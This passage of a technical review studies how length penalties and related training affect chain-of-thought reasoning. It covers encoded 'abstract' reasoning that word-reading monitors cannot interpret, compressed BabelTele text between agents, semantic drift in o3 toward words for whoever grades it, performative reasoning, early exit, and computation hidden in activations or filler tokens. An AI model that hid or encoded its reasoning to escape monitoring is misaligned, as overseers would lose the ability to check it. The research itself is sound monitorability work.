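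The table compares Qwen3-8B after this training with the same model trained to reason in words, also with reinforcement learning. The token counts include the final response.

| Test | Score, words | Tokens, words | Score, abstract | Tokens, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
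| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

The largest reduction in tokens was on MATH-500, where the model used 11.6 times fewer and lost 1.8 points of accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model used 11.0 times fewer and lost 0.4 points. On AIME, the reduction was only 2.7-fold. Since the abstract string can't exceed 128 tokens, the model must have written more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text per problem on average, and it may have done much of its reasoning in that text.

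The abstract tokens also contributed less to the MATH-500 score than the headline figure suggests. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on problems and answers, with no reasoning in between, scored 85.8%, so most of these problems didn't need a separate chain. But the order and number of abstract tokens did matter. Shuffling the tokens within each string lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, while shuffling the steps of written chains lowered it by 11 points. Cutting the strings to 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6%. A string of identical, content-free tokens produced a lower score than the original model's.

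Ramji and colleagues tried vocabularies of 1 to 512 tokens. Performance rose up to about 64 tokens, then levelled off or fell. In principle, a larger vocabulary carries more bits per token, but the model has to learn a use for every symbol and gets little training on rare ones, so the ten-bit argument has a practical limit.

The model's use of its vocabulary became very uneven after reinforcement learning. It used TOKEN_F far more than any other token, a few others fairly often, and many hardly at all. The frequencies roughly followed a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses certain tokens for recurring concepts. They may be right, but such patterns are weak evidence of meaning. Chaabouni and colleagues note that random typing can reproduce another regularity of language, the tendency of frequent words to be short.

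Abstract Chain-of-Thought is fully encoded reasoning. Markers show where it begins and ends, so nobody would mistake it for an ordinary explanation, but a monitor that reads words can't extract any meaning from it. The shuffling test can show that a string matters, but not what any of its tokens mean.

### Dense text that other models can read

Models don't need special training to write text that people struggle to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress documents for "another equally intelligent LLM". The researchers told the models to pick the most informative words from any language and allowed them to replace phrases with symbols or emoji. They call the resulting text BabelTele.

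By several measures, BabelTele was no longer ordinary writing. The perplexity of ten long passages, measured with Llama-3-8B, rose from 9.6 in the original to 176.6 in BabelTele, compared with 11.3 for ordinary summaries. Seven other models showed similar increases. In a test with only 30 questions, university students answered less accurately when they read the passages in BabelTele, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate. In the best reported result, BabelTele kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length, with meaning judged mainly by answers to questions about a document.

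BabelTele is closer to a shared shorthand than to a private code, which should work best for the model that wrote it. Zhu and colleagues had six models compress passages, then had each model answer 214 questions about every version. Accuracy depended more on which model had compressed the passage than on which model read it. Kimi, for example, answered 93.0% of the questions correctly from the original passages, 89.3% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 68.7% from its own.

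In one of the examples, a compressed court judgment, the line "π&Δ1 sign K for", followed by a picture of a house, records that the buyer and the first defendant signed a contract for a property. American law students use π, Δ and K in the same way in their lecture notes, which suggests that the shorthand comes from existing legal notation. Other parts of the text mix in Chinese legal terms, so a reader might need two languages and some legal training, but would not need a key from the model.

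Reading compressed text can require extra computation. DeepSeek used an average of 473 reasoning tokens to answer questions about the original passages, 1,613 with Gemini's compressed versions and 2,493 with Kimi's. A developer who penalized a document's length but not the reader's reasoning would save less computation than expected.

The models wrote BabelTele when prompted to compress finished documents. In a chain of thought, by contrast, a model has to work out what comes next as it writes. The experiment does show that models can easily produce a dense, hard-to-read style, so a length penalty could reinforce that style if it appeared in a few successful responses.

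Developers also have a commercial reason to use such text between models. When Zhu and colleagues had two agents exchange compressed messages during a research task, the agents used 39% to 44% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of their original score. Anyone supervising teams of agents would then have to read BabelTele or trust another model to translate it.

### Illegible reasoning in deployed models

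DeepSeek V3.2's developers trained it with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines how the model solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Its reasoning chains began in nearly complete sentences, but later the model dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names.

The model's abbreviations probably aren't a code for saving tokens, even though they look like the beginning of a compressed language. In DeepSeek's vocabulary, "dog" is one token but the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two, and "fish" is one but "Fs" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89.

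The essay concludes that the model was imitating the way people write quick notes. As further evidence, it cites a Chinese phrase containing a typo that people make when they enter characters by sound, which the model must have learned from human text. Length penalties may still have contributed, since dropping verbs does save tokens. A penalty that made note-like text more common would also have made the abbreviations found in such text more common, even though they save no tokens.

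OpenAI's o3 has produced much stranger text, including the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the essay cites an analysis that found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. Repeating a word saves no tokens, so a length penalty is a poor explanation. Another commenter, who worked on a study of o3, attributes most of this repetition to safety training done after the model had learned to solve problems.

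The same commenter is more concerned about semantic drift, a gradual change in what ordinary words mean. OpenAI described this in a March 2026 study of how o3 came to reason about its grading. Over training, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be checking its work. The researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review, whereas the nonsense words had been easy to spot.

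A drifting word doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. It has a meaning that readers don't know, like a private code, and it looks ordinary, like a hidden message, although there is no sign that the model chose it to deceive anyone. A reader who took "watchers" literally would misunderstand the reasoning without noticing, and a readability rating would not reveal the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning normally causes drift. The essay's author regards o3 as an exception and expects developers to correct such habits, because they bring no benefit. The researcher who worked on o3 replies that other companies' models may write clean English only because those companies trained the chains directly. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how each model was trained. Not all later OpenAI models have become cleaner. According to a system card quoted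 in the comments, 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context.

One well-known report of illegible reasoning turned out to reflect mostly a technical fault. A paper had given DeepSeek R1's reasoning an average illegibility score of 4.3, and some chains were complete gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and 100 science questions, but had a different company run the model. The average score fell to 2.3. The share of chains scoring 7 or higher dropped from 20.3% to zero, and the share of wrong answers from 40.3% to 28.8%. The first company had probably set up the model badly. The paper's author accepted the criticism, and added that the judge scoring the chains had also given some high scores for being difficult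 rather than unreadable.

Reports about newer models describe something milder. Anthropic found the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, notes some increase in illegible thinking and occasional passages of highly compressed reasoning, though little that was completely inscrutable. This density could come from a length penalty, from drift, or from a capable model skipping obvious steps. Counting tokens, as the essay did with DeepSeek's abbreviations, could help distinguish these causes. If a plain version of a passage takes no more tokens than the original, a need to save tokens can't explain the original wording.

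## Reasoning that is never written down

When a length penalty shortens a chain of thought, the missing text may not have contributed to the answer, or the model may now do the same reasoning in its activations. Models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, and a penalty could remove that text with little loss of accuracy. Models can also learn to internalise steps, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. Researchers have mostly studied both possibilities in models they had not trained to be brief, so their results show only what a penalty could remove or displace.

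### Writing on after the answer is settled

Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation after the model has internally settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for it in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They gave both models questions with four options. At many points in each chain, they estimated which option the model would finally choose, using three methods:

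- A probe takes a weighted average of one layer's vectors over all the tokens so far and gives a probability for each option.
- Forced answering cuts the chain at that point and prompts the model for a letter.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option the model has committed to, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't show one.

If the probe identifies the eventual answer a tenth of the way through the chain and the monitor identifies it only near the end, the text in between did not include information that the activations already contained. Boppana and colleagues judge how performative a chain is by the size of this gap.

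On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers were very accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, where the science questions are harder and take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers also calculated the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so easy and hard questions differed much less in that model.

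One easy question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, it noticed that the question specified Python 3, and the answer favoured in the text and the probe's reading changed at about the same time.

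The gap probably overstates how much of the text is for show, because the monitor could name an option only once the text pointed to one. A model that recalled the answer immediately, gave its reasons and then named the option would also produce a large gap, but most readers would call that text an explanation.

In larger models, the probe could decode the answer earlier in the chain. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A small model may therefore need text that a large model could do without. Most experiments with length penalties have used small models, so they may underestimate how much text a penalty could safely remove from a large model's reasoning.

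Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations, signalled by phrases such as "wait", usually reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Such steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. This roughly twofold difference is only moderate evidence for the conclusion, and the steps did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading.

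If the later text doesn't contribute to the answer, cutting it should barely reduce accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold halved token use and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The researchers report token savings of up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, at what they call similar accuracy.

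### The commitment boundary

In June 2026, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the sentence at which an answer becomes stable. They cut each chain after every sentence, prompted the model for its final answer and recorded its confidence *p*, the probability of the most likely first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

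boundary = the sentence *i* with the largest p(i) − p(i − 1)

If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence. Real chains often had a similar jump. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family. The 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues had found that question difficulty mattered most. The two studies examined different chains, which may explain part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are where one would expect the most performative text.

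The text before the boundary often contained real changes of mind, so a penalty that removed it would remove actual reasoning. Chains in which the model made and later abandoned at least one confident guess were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens versus 306). When GPT-OSS-20B attempted the same MATH-500 problem several times, it tended to make the same intermediate guesses.

Scalena and colleagues tested the text before and after the boundary by raising or lowering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems by up to 5. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered half the numbers, it did so in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

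This comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers removed everything after the boundary in the runs with altered early numbers, but kept the unaltered early part in the other runs. The last figure also means that altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model does not ignore that text. It may still gain nothing from the text when the numbers are right, since a false number can mislead the model even if it did not need the correct one.

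Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They add that it may have uses their test can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with a follow-up question. The test forces the model to answer, which shows only what it would say if it had to stop.

### Why a readable answer may not be a decision

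A probe may succeed only because the model is about to name a candidate answer. A chain of thought that compares several candidates has to name them, and just before the model writes each name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) separates this signal from information about the final answer.

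They gave models synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. In each response, they selected the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, where the text had not yet named the right one. They then trained one probe at that token to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer.

| Model | Next mention | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
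|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probe could read the final answer only shortly before Qwen3.5-4B wrote it in its conclusion. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Someone who tested only the last position might have concluded that the answer was already fixed.

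In an exploratory experiment, the researchers replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. A model's next words can therefore be easy to read from its activations and easy to change, yet have little effect on its final answer.

However, Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with extended thinking on and a probe that, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, read the whole chain so far. This time the final answer was much easier to predict than the next mention. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next mention beat it by 23. Even before the model had referred to any option, the gain for the final answer was 40 points.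 The task, model, positions and probe all differed from the first experiment, so it is unclear which of them reversed the result.

The measurements of Boppana and colleagues therefore still hold, but the objection weakens what one can infer from them. A probe can show that a model favours an answer, as it did early in the Python example, but the model may still switch to another. Forcing the model to answer at once avoids the problem of upcoming mentions, but the prompt may push the model into a choice it would not otherwise have made yet.

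### Stopping the chain early

Early exit from the chain ends the written reasoning before the model would have ended it, whereas early exit from the layers shortens each forward pass. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of early exit from the chain that need no training. DEER stops the reasoning once the model's average confidence in its tokens passes a threshold. Dynasor prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops after eight consecutive answers agree.

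TERMINATOR is a trained probe. Nagle and colleagues use a language model to mark where each finished chain first arrives at its final answer, right or wrong. They then train a single transformer layer on the vectors from the reasoning model's last layer to predict, at every token, whether the chain has passed that point. The chain ends when most of the last ten predictions are yes. Over four sets of mathematics, programming and science problems, this shortened chains by 14% to 55% on average. On MATH-500, it cut Qwen3-8B's average response time from 33 seconds to 14.

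Stopping early can also lose correct answers. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to stop GPT-OSS-20B at the commitment boundary. On MATH-500, it saved 39% of the tokens but kept 89% of the accuracy. A more cautious version, which waited for five positive predictions in a row, saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, which were not in its training data, the probe saved 6% of the tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

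Such probes learn from labels assigned after the final answer is known, which makes checking look more wasteful than it is. Suppose a model rechecks 100 answers and corrects five. The recheck is labeled idle in the 95 chains where the final answer had already appeared, and necessary in the other five. A probe that can't tell the two kinds of chain apart would stop all 100 at the first answer, and the model would lose the five corrections.

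These methods leave the weights of the reasoning model unchanged, so they can't teach it to settle on an answer sooner, but training for early exit might. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) describes a reward that falls as the share of the response after the first correct answer grows. A response with 1,000 tokens before the answer and 1,000 after it has a share of 50%. With 4,000 before, the share is 20%, so the reward doesn't penalize long derivations. Wrong answers earn no reward. A second penalty discourages repetitive reasoning before the answer, which seems wise, because a model could otherwise reduce the share by delaying its answer with the kind of text that Boppana and colleagues call performative.

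An ordinary length penalty also rewards ending the chain of thought early, even when checking still helps. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and a 500-token recheck raises this to 84%. The recheck adds 0.04 to the expected reward, but a penalty of 0.0003 per token subtracts 0.15, so training favours dropping it. The recheck would be worth keeping only if the penalty were below 0.00008 per token.

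It is uncertain whether real penalties make models settle too early. If a model stopped reasoning before it had resolved the question, its answers would probably vary more between attempts. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found such a loss of consistency in the settings where NSG fell, by 1 to 9 percentage points. But Qwen3-4B became more consistent on the bank task, which early settling could also explain if the model fell back on a habitual answer.

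Researchers could test this more directly by locating the commitment boundary before and after training with a penalty. If the penalty cuts only idle text, the boundary should stay at about the same number of tokens while the text after it shrinks. If the boundary comes sooner and accuracy falls, the model is committing to an answer too early. If it comes sooner and accuracy holds, the model has either dropped unnecessary steps or now does some steps without writing them down. The token counts in *ConPress* come closest to such a test. The text before the first correct answer shrank with little change in accuracy, but that model had not been trained with a penalty.

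### Removing written steps one stage at a time

Models can learn to do without steps they once needed to write. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained one network to predict the activations of another that wrote out its steps, so that it could use those activations without the text. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced stepwise internalisation, a simpler method that works better.

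They start with a model that has learned to write every step. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, it writes 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed because that makes them easier to predict. The researchers delete the first token of the working from the training examples and train the model further. They then delete the next token, and continue until only the question and the answer remain. With *s* of the *m* tokens removed, training minimises

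−log P(remaining steps *s* + 1 to *m*, and the answer | question)

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, so the researchers reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that tracks statistics on past updates. They also occasionally delete a few tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage. Training went worse without either measure, and also when they removed tokens twice as fast.

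The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters.

| Multiplication | Tokens of working | All steps written | Trained only on answers | Steps removed in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits by 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 digits by 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 digits by 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 digits by 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The last two columns describe the same network answering without written steps. It evidently had the capacity for the calculation, but training on answers alone did not teach it how to do it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* gives theoretical support for this. For tasks such as parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even), learning from written steps can reduce the number of examples a model needs from exponential to polynomial, and the paper proves that this advantage remains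 when training removes the steps.

The results on word problems were more modest. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 38% when trained only on answers and 51% after stepwise removal. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 74% with written steps and 28% when trained only on answers, and stepwise removal raised the latter score by only 3 points, to 31%. GPT-2 Small also failed to internalise all the working for 11-digit multiplication, but with part of the working still written, it scored above 70% and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out all of it.

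A length penalty applies similar gradual pressure. If a model skips a step and still gets the right answer, the penalty makes that response more likely, and later training can build on it. Deng, Choi and Shieber's experiment shows that gradual training can internalise steps, but it did not involve a length penalty. They supplied the right answer at every stage and chose which token to remove next. Under a length penalty, the model has to find a shorter working solution by chance, and often it can shorten its response more easily, for example by dropping a recheck.

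### What latent chains compute

A correct answer without written steps doesn't prove that the model internally carried out the steps it would have written. This is easier to study with latent chains, in which a model produces a series of vectors instead of written reasoning and takes each one back as input without turning it into words. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), the Coconut method trains these vectors only through the final answer, while CODI also trains them to match the reasoning of a version of the model that writes its steps. SIM-CoT adds a training signal for every latent step, which makes training more stable.

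Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined small CODI models on a task where each step depends on the one before. The first state is the first input. Each later state is

new state = (old state × next input + 1) mod 50

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 4, 9 and 6, the states are 4, 37 and 23. The model had three layers and six latent positions, and it had to give the last state without writing the 37.

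To look for the intermediate state, Liang and Pan used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to vectors from earlier layers. It gave the right intermediate state an average probability of 36% to 71%, depending on the latent position. They then used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Changing the second input made the model's answer wrong. Copying in the right vectors at the marker that opens the latent chain fully restored accuracy, and copying them in at the first latent position restored about 80%. The last input took a separate route, going almost directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate state.

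With three steps, both intermediate states were present. With four to 31 steps, only the last one or two intermediate states were reliably readable. Allowing up to 20 latent positions did not produce a fuller chain.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much of the earlier input the model must remember to do the task. Suppose one input is 25. Multiplying the old state by 25 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 gives 0 if the old state was even and 25 if it was odd, so the earlier inputs now matter only through whether that state was odd or even. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and therefore discard some information in this way. A model can therefore often get the answer from the last few steps and a rough summary of the rest. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no input discarded anything. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the intermediate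 states were no longer readable. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary tables of states.

These are tiny models on artificial tasks, and none had a length penalty. Still, the results suggest that missing text may be hard to recover from activations, because the activations may not contain some of the missing steps. For example, a model that once wrote thirty steps may now use a shortcut that gives the right answer for most inputs, in which case a probe for the tenth step would find nothing.

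### Accuracy gained from tokens without content

Some models can use extra tokens that carry no information about the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 models answer immediately, with no written reasoning. They then repeated the test with a fixed filler sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. The table shows accuracy for some of the models on nested arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers.

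| Model | Arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained even more on arithmetic, rising from 61.7% to 91.7%. However, the researchers could not insert the filler for that model and had to have it write the numbers itself, which may bias the comparison. GPT-5.5, tested in the same way, had little room to improve because it scored 99.8% on arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without any filler. Some models can therefore now solve problems like these without writing anything.

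Filler tokens can't extend a serial calculation the way a written result does, because they are the same whatever the model has worked out so far. They do add positions where the layers can work in parallel, and later positions can attend to the results. This may explain why filler tokens improve accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues tested this explanation in Qwen3-235B on a task of counting the variables in a piece of code. Using a list of animal names as filler raised the model's accuracy considerably, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

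The researchers copied the residual stream at the filler positions from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying it in the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying it at layer 70 or above made accuracy worse. Copying a single position was never enough. From layer 15 onwards, a probe could decode the correct answer better in runs with animal names than in runs with Fibonacci numbers. The useful signal seems to arise in the early layers and spread across the whole filler sequence.

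Other results don't fit the idea of hidden calculation. On multiplication without solved examples, filler tokens still helped when the researchers prevented them from attending to anything before them, including the question. The model could not have used those tokens to work on the question, so they must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. Filler can also disrupt a model. When the filler consisted of lists of words, Qwen3.5-397B stopped giving short answers and its accuracy on multiplication fell to almost zero.

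Training did not strengthen the effect. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits, but any advantage from using filler did not last into testing. Training on examples also failed to teach the model to benefit from filler. These experiments show that some models can do unwritten computation, but not that pressure to be brief makes them do it.

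### When there is a length penalty

Baherwani and colleagues did run one experiment that charged for length. They gave Qwen3-235B two grade-school problems at once, had it write reasoning for both, and rewarded it for the second answer:

reward = second answer correct − (length of second reasoning / length of both)

The model could have increased its reward by hiding work on the second problem in its reasoning about the first. Instead, it padded the first piece of reasoning with more text about the first problem, which made the second piece a smaller share of the total. Deleting the first piece did not reduce accuracy on the second problem, while deleting the second piece did, so the model had not moved work from the second piece to the first. This is weak evidence about ordinary length penalties, though, because padding would not have increased the reward if the penalty had counted all the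 tokens.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used a more standard penalty of 0.005 per token on Llama-3.2-1B, which had learned to write short solutions. After 50 training steps, its average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The removed text had evidently helped the model answer correctly, and the model had not internalised enough of it to compensate. The average reward, which is accuracy minus the token penalty, still rose from about 0.15 before training to 0.21 after it.

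Stepwise removal reduced accuracy less in a much smaller network. GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell from 41% with written steps to 30% with none, a loss of 11 points compared with Llama's 18. The comparison is rough, because GPT-2 Small started from a lower score and its written steps were only about 24 tokens long, but it suggests that Llama could have internalised more under gentler or better guided training. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also reports that accuracy collapses sharply once a penalty pushes responses below a length that depends on the model's capacity.

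None of this shows what happened in the models that became much briefer and stayed accurate, such as Arora and Zanette's. To find out, researchers could choose an intermediate result that a penalised model no longer writes, such as a subtotal in a word problem. They could look for the subtotal with a probe, then copy in activations from a version of the problem with a different subtotal. If the answer changed to match, the model would still be using the step internally. A failed probe would be harder to interpret. Han and colleagues, who had several probes that did not train properly, warn that such a failure is not evidence that the information is absent.

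## Charging for depth: early exit from the layers

If the substitution hypothesis is right, a penalty on depth should move work from a model's activations into its text. An ordinary transformer cannot respond to such a penalty, because it runs every layer for every token. Developers first have to add early exit, which lets the model predict a token from an intermediate layer and skip the remaining layers.

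### Predictions from intermediate layers

A transformer's output step multiplies the last layer's vector by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so the same calculation also works further down:

prediction at layer *l* = softmax(*W* × *h*)

Here *W* is the output matrix, *h* is the residual stream after layer *l*, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This is the logit lens, which Liang and Pan used to look for intermediate states. It comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), in which nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2 and named it after the scores, which are called logits.

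In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After the words "GPT-3, an", which the text continued with "autoregressive", some layers favoured "enormous" or "massive". By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually near the top of the ranking. In one exception, a passage that repeated the words "when people say plasma", the model settled on the second "plasma" only in its very last layers, although it just had to copy the word.

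The lens works partly because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep information in the same format. But a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. It would compute the same thing, but the lens would produce nonsense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this reliance on the output format as a critical limitation, and adds that the lens can't establish whether the model uses the tokens the lens decodes. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information the model relies on later may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

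### Ponder costs, exits and skipped layers

The idea of charging a network for its processing steps is older than the transformer. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that apply the same layer repeatedly. He added a halting unit, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step. The network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99, and its output is a weighted average over the steps. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after three steps and gives them weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so that the weights add up to 1. Training minimises

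error + τ × (number of steps + last weight)

In this example, the penalty is 3.2τ. It includes the last weight because the number of steps changes in jumps, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

Graves tested the method on deciding whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks that couldn't take extra steps were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra steps and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. The results were quite sensitive to τ, just as results with a length penalty are sensitive to its coefficient.

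Graves also found that networks could keep a badly chosen penalty low while still running many steps. When he penalized the expected number of steps, they learned to output a first number just below the threshold and then zeros until a much later step. With a first number of 0.98 and a stop at step ten, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network runs all ten. The networks made the last step's vectors so large that they dominated the average despite their small weight.

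*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied early exit to an eight-layer transformer that generates text. The method, CALM, trains every layer to predict the next token. During generation, the model exits at the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. One measure of confidence is the gap between the two highest token probabilities. On news summaries, a hypothetical perfect rule, which exits as soon as a layer's top guess matches the last layer's, needed 1.53 layers per token and hardly affected quality. Practical rules needed more layers but still made the model up to about three times faster.

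*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes two complications. Deciding whether to exit usually requires a prediction over the whole vocabulary, which itself takes a lot of computation. In CALM, this sometimes increased the total arithmetic even though the model used fewer layers. Later tokens also attend to earlier ones at every layer, so a token that exits early leaves gaps in the layers above. Schuster and colleagues filled these gaps by copying the exit layer's vector upwards.

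Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *LayerSkip* that early exit could save much less computation in an ordinary model. On one programming prompt, Llama 1 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers to reach its final prediction, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The model needed all 32 layers to predict the "for" that opens a loop. They therefore trained models to depend less on their later layers. During training, they skipped layers at random, later ones more often, and added the prediction errors of intermediate layers to the loss.

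Their fastest way of running these models uses the lower layers to draft several tokens and the upper layers to check them all at once, with speedups of up to 2.16 times. This saves time but doesn't limit hidden computation, because every token still passes through the whole network.

### How exit training changes the middle layers

Ordinary training requires only the last layer's vector to be in a format that the output step can decode. The logit lens applies that step to lower layers, so it relies on their vectors being in the same format. Exit training enforces this by applying the output step to lower layers and penalising their errors. When a model exits at a layer, the lens reading there is its actual output.

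Elhoushi and colleagues provide direct evidence of the change. The table compares existing models before and after further training with LayerSkip. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

| Model | Middle-layer perplexity, before | After | Last-layer MMLU score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 | 8.12 | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 | 10.5 | 55.2% | 53.7% |
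| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 | 12.2 | 66.5% | 60.5% |

The middle layers went from producing gibberish to predicting text fairly well, though the full model's exam scores fell somewhat. These layers still lacked much of the full model's knowledge. On open-ended factual questions, Llama 2 7B's middle layer improved from about 0.1% to 4%, while its last layer scored 23%.

Exit training should therefore make an intermediate layer easier to read as a guess about the next token. It is less likely to make a plan for a later sentence readable, because it rewards good next-token prediction, and a vector can carry other information that barely affects that prediction.

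### The case for penalising depth

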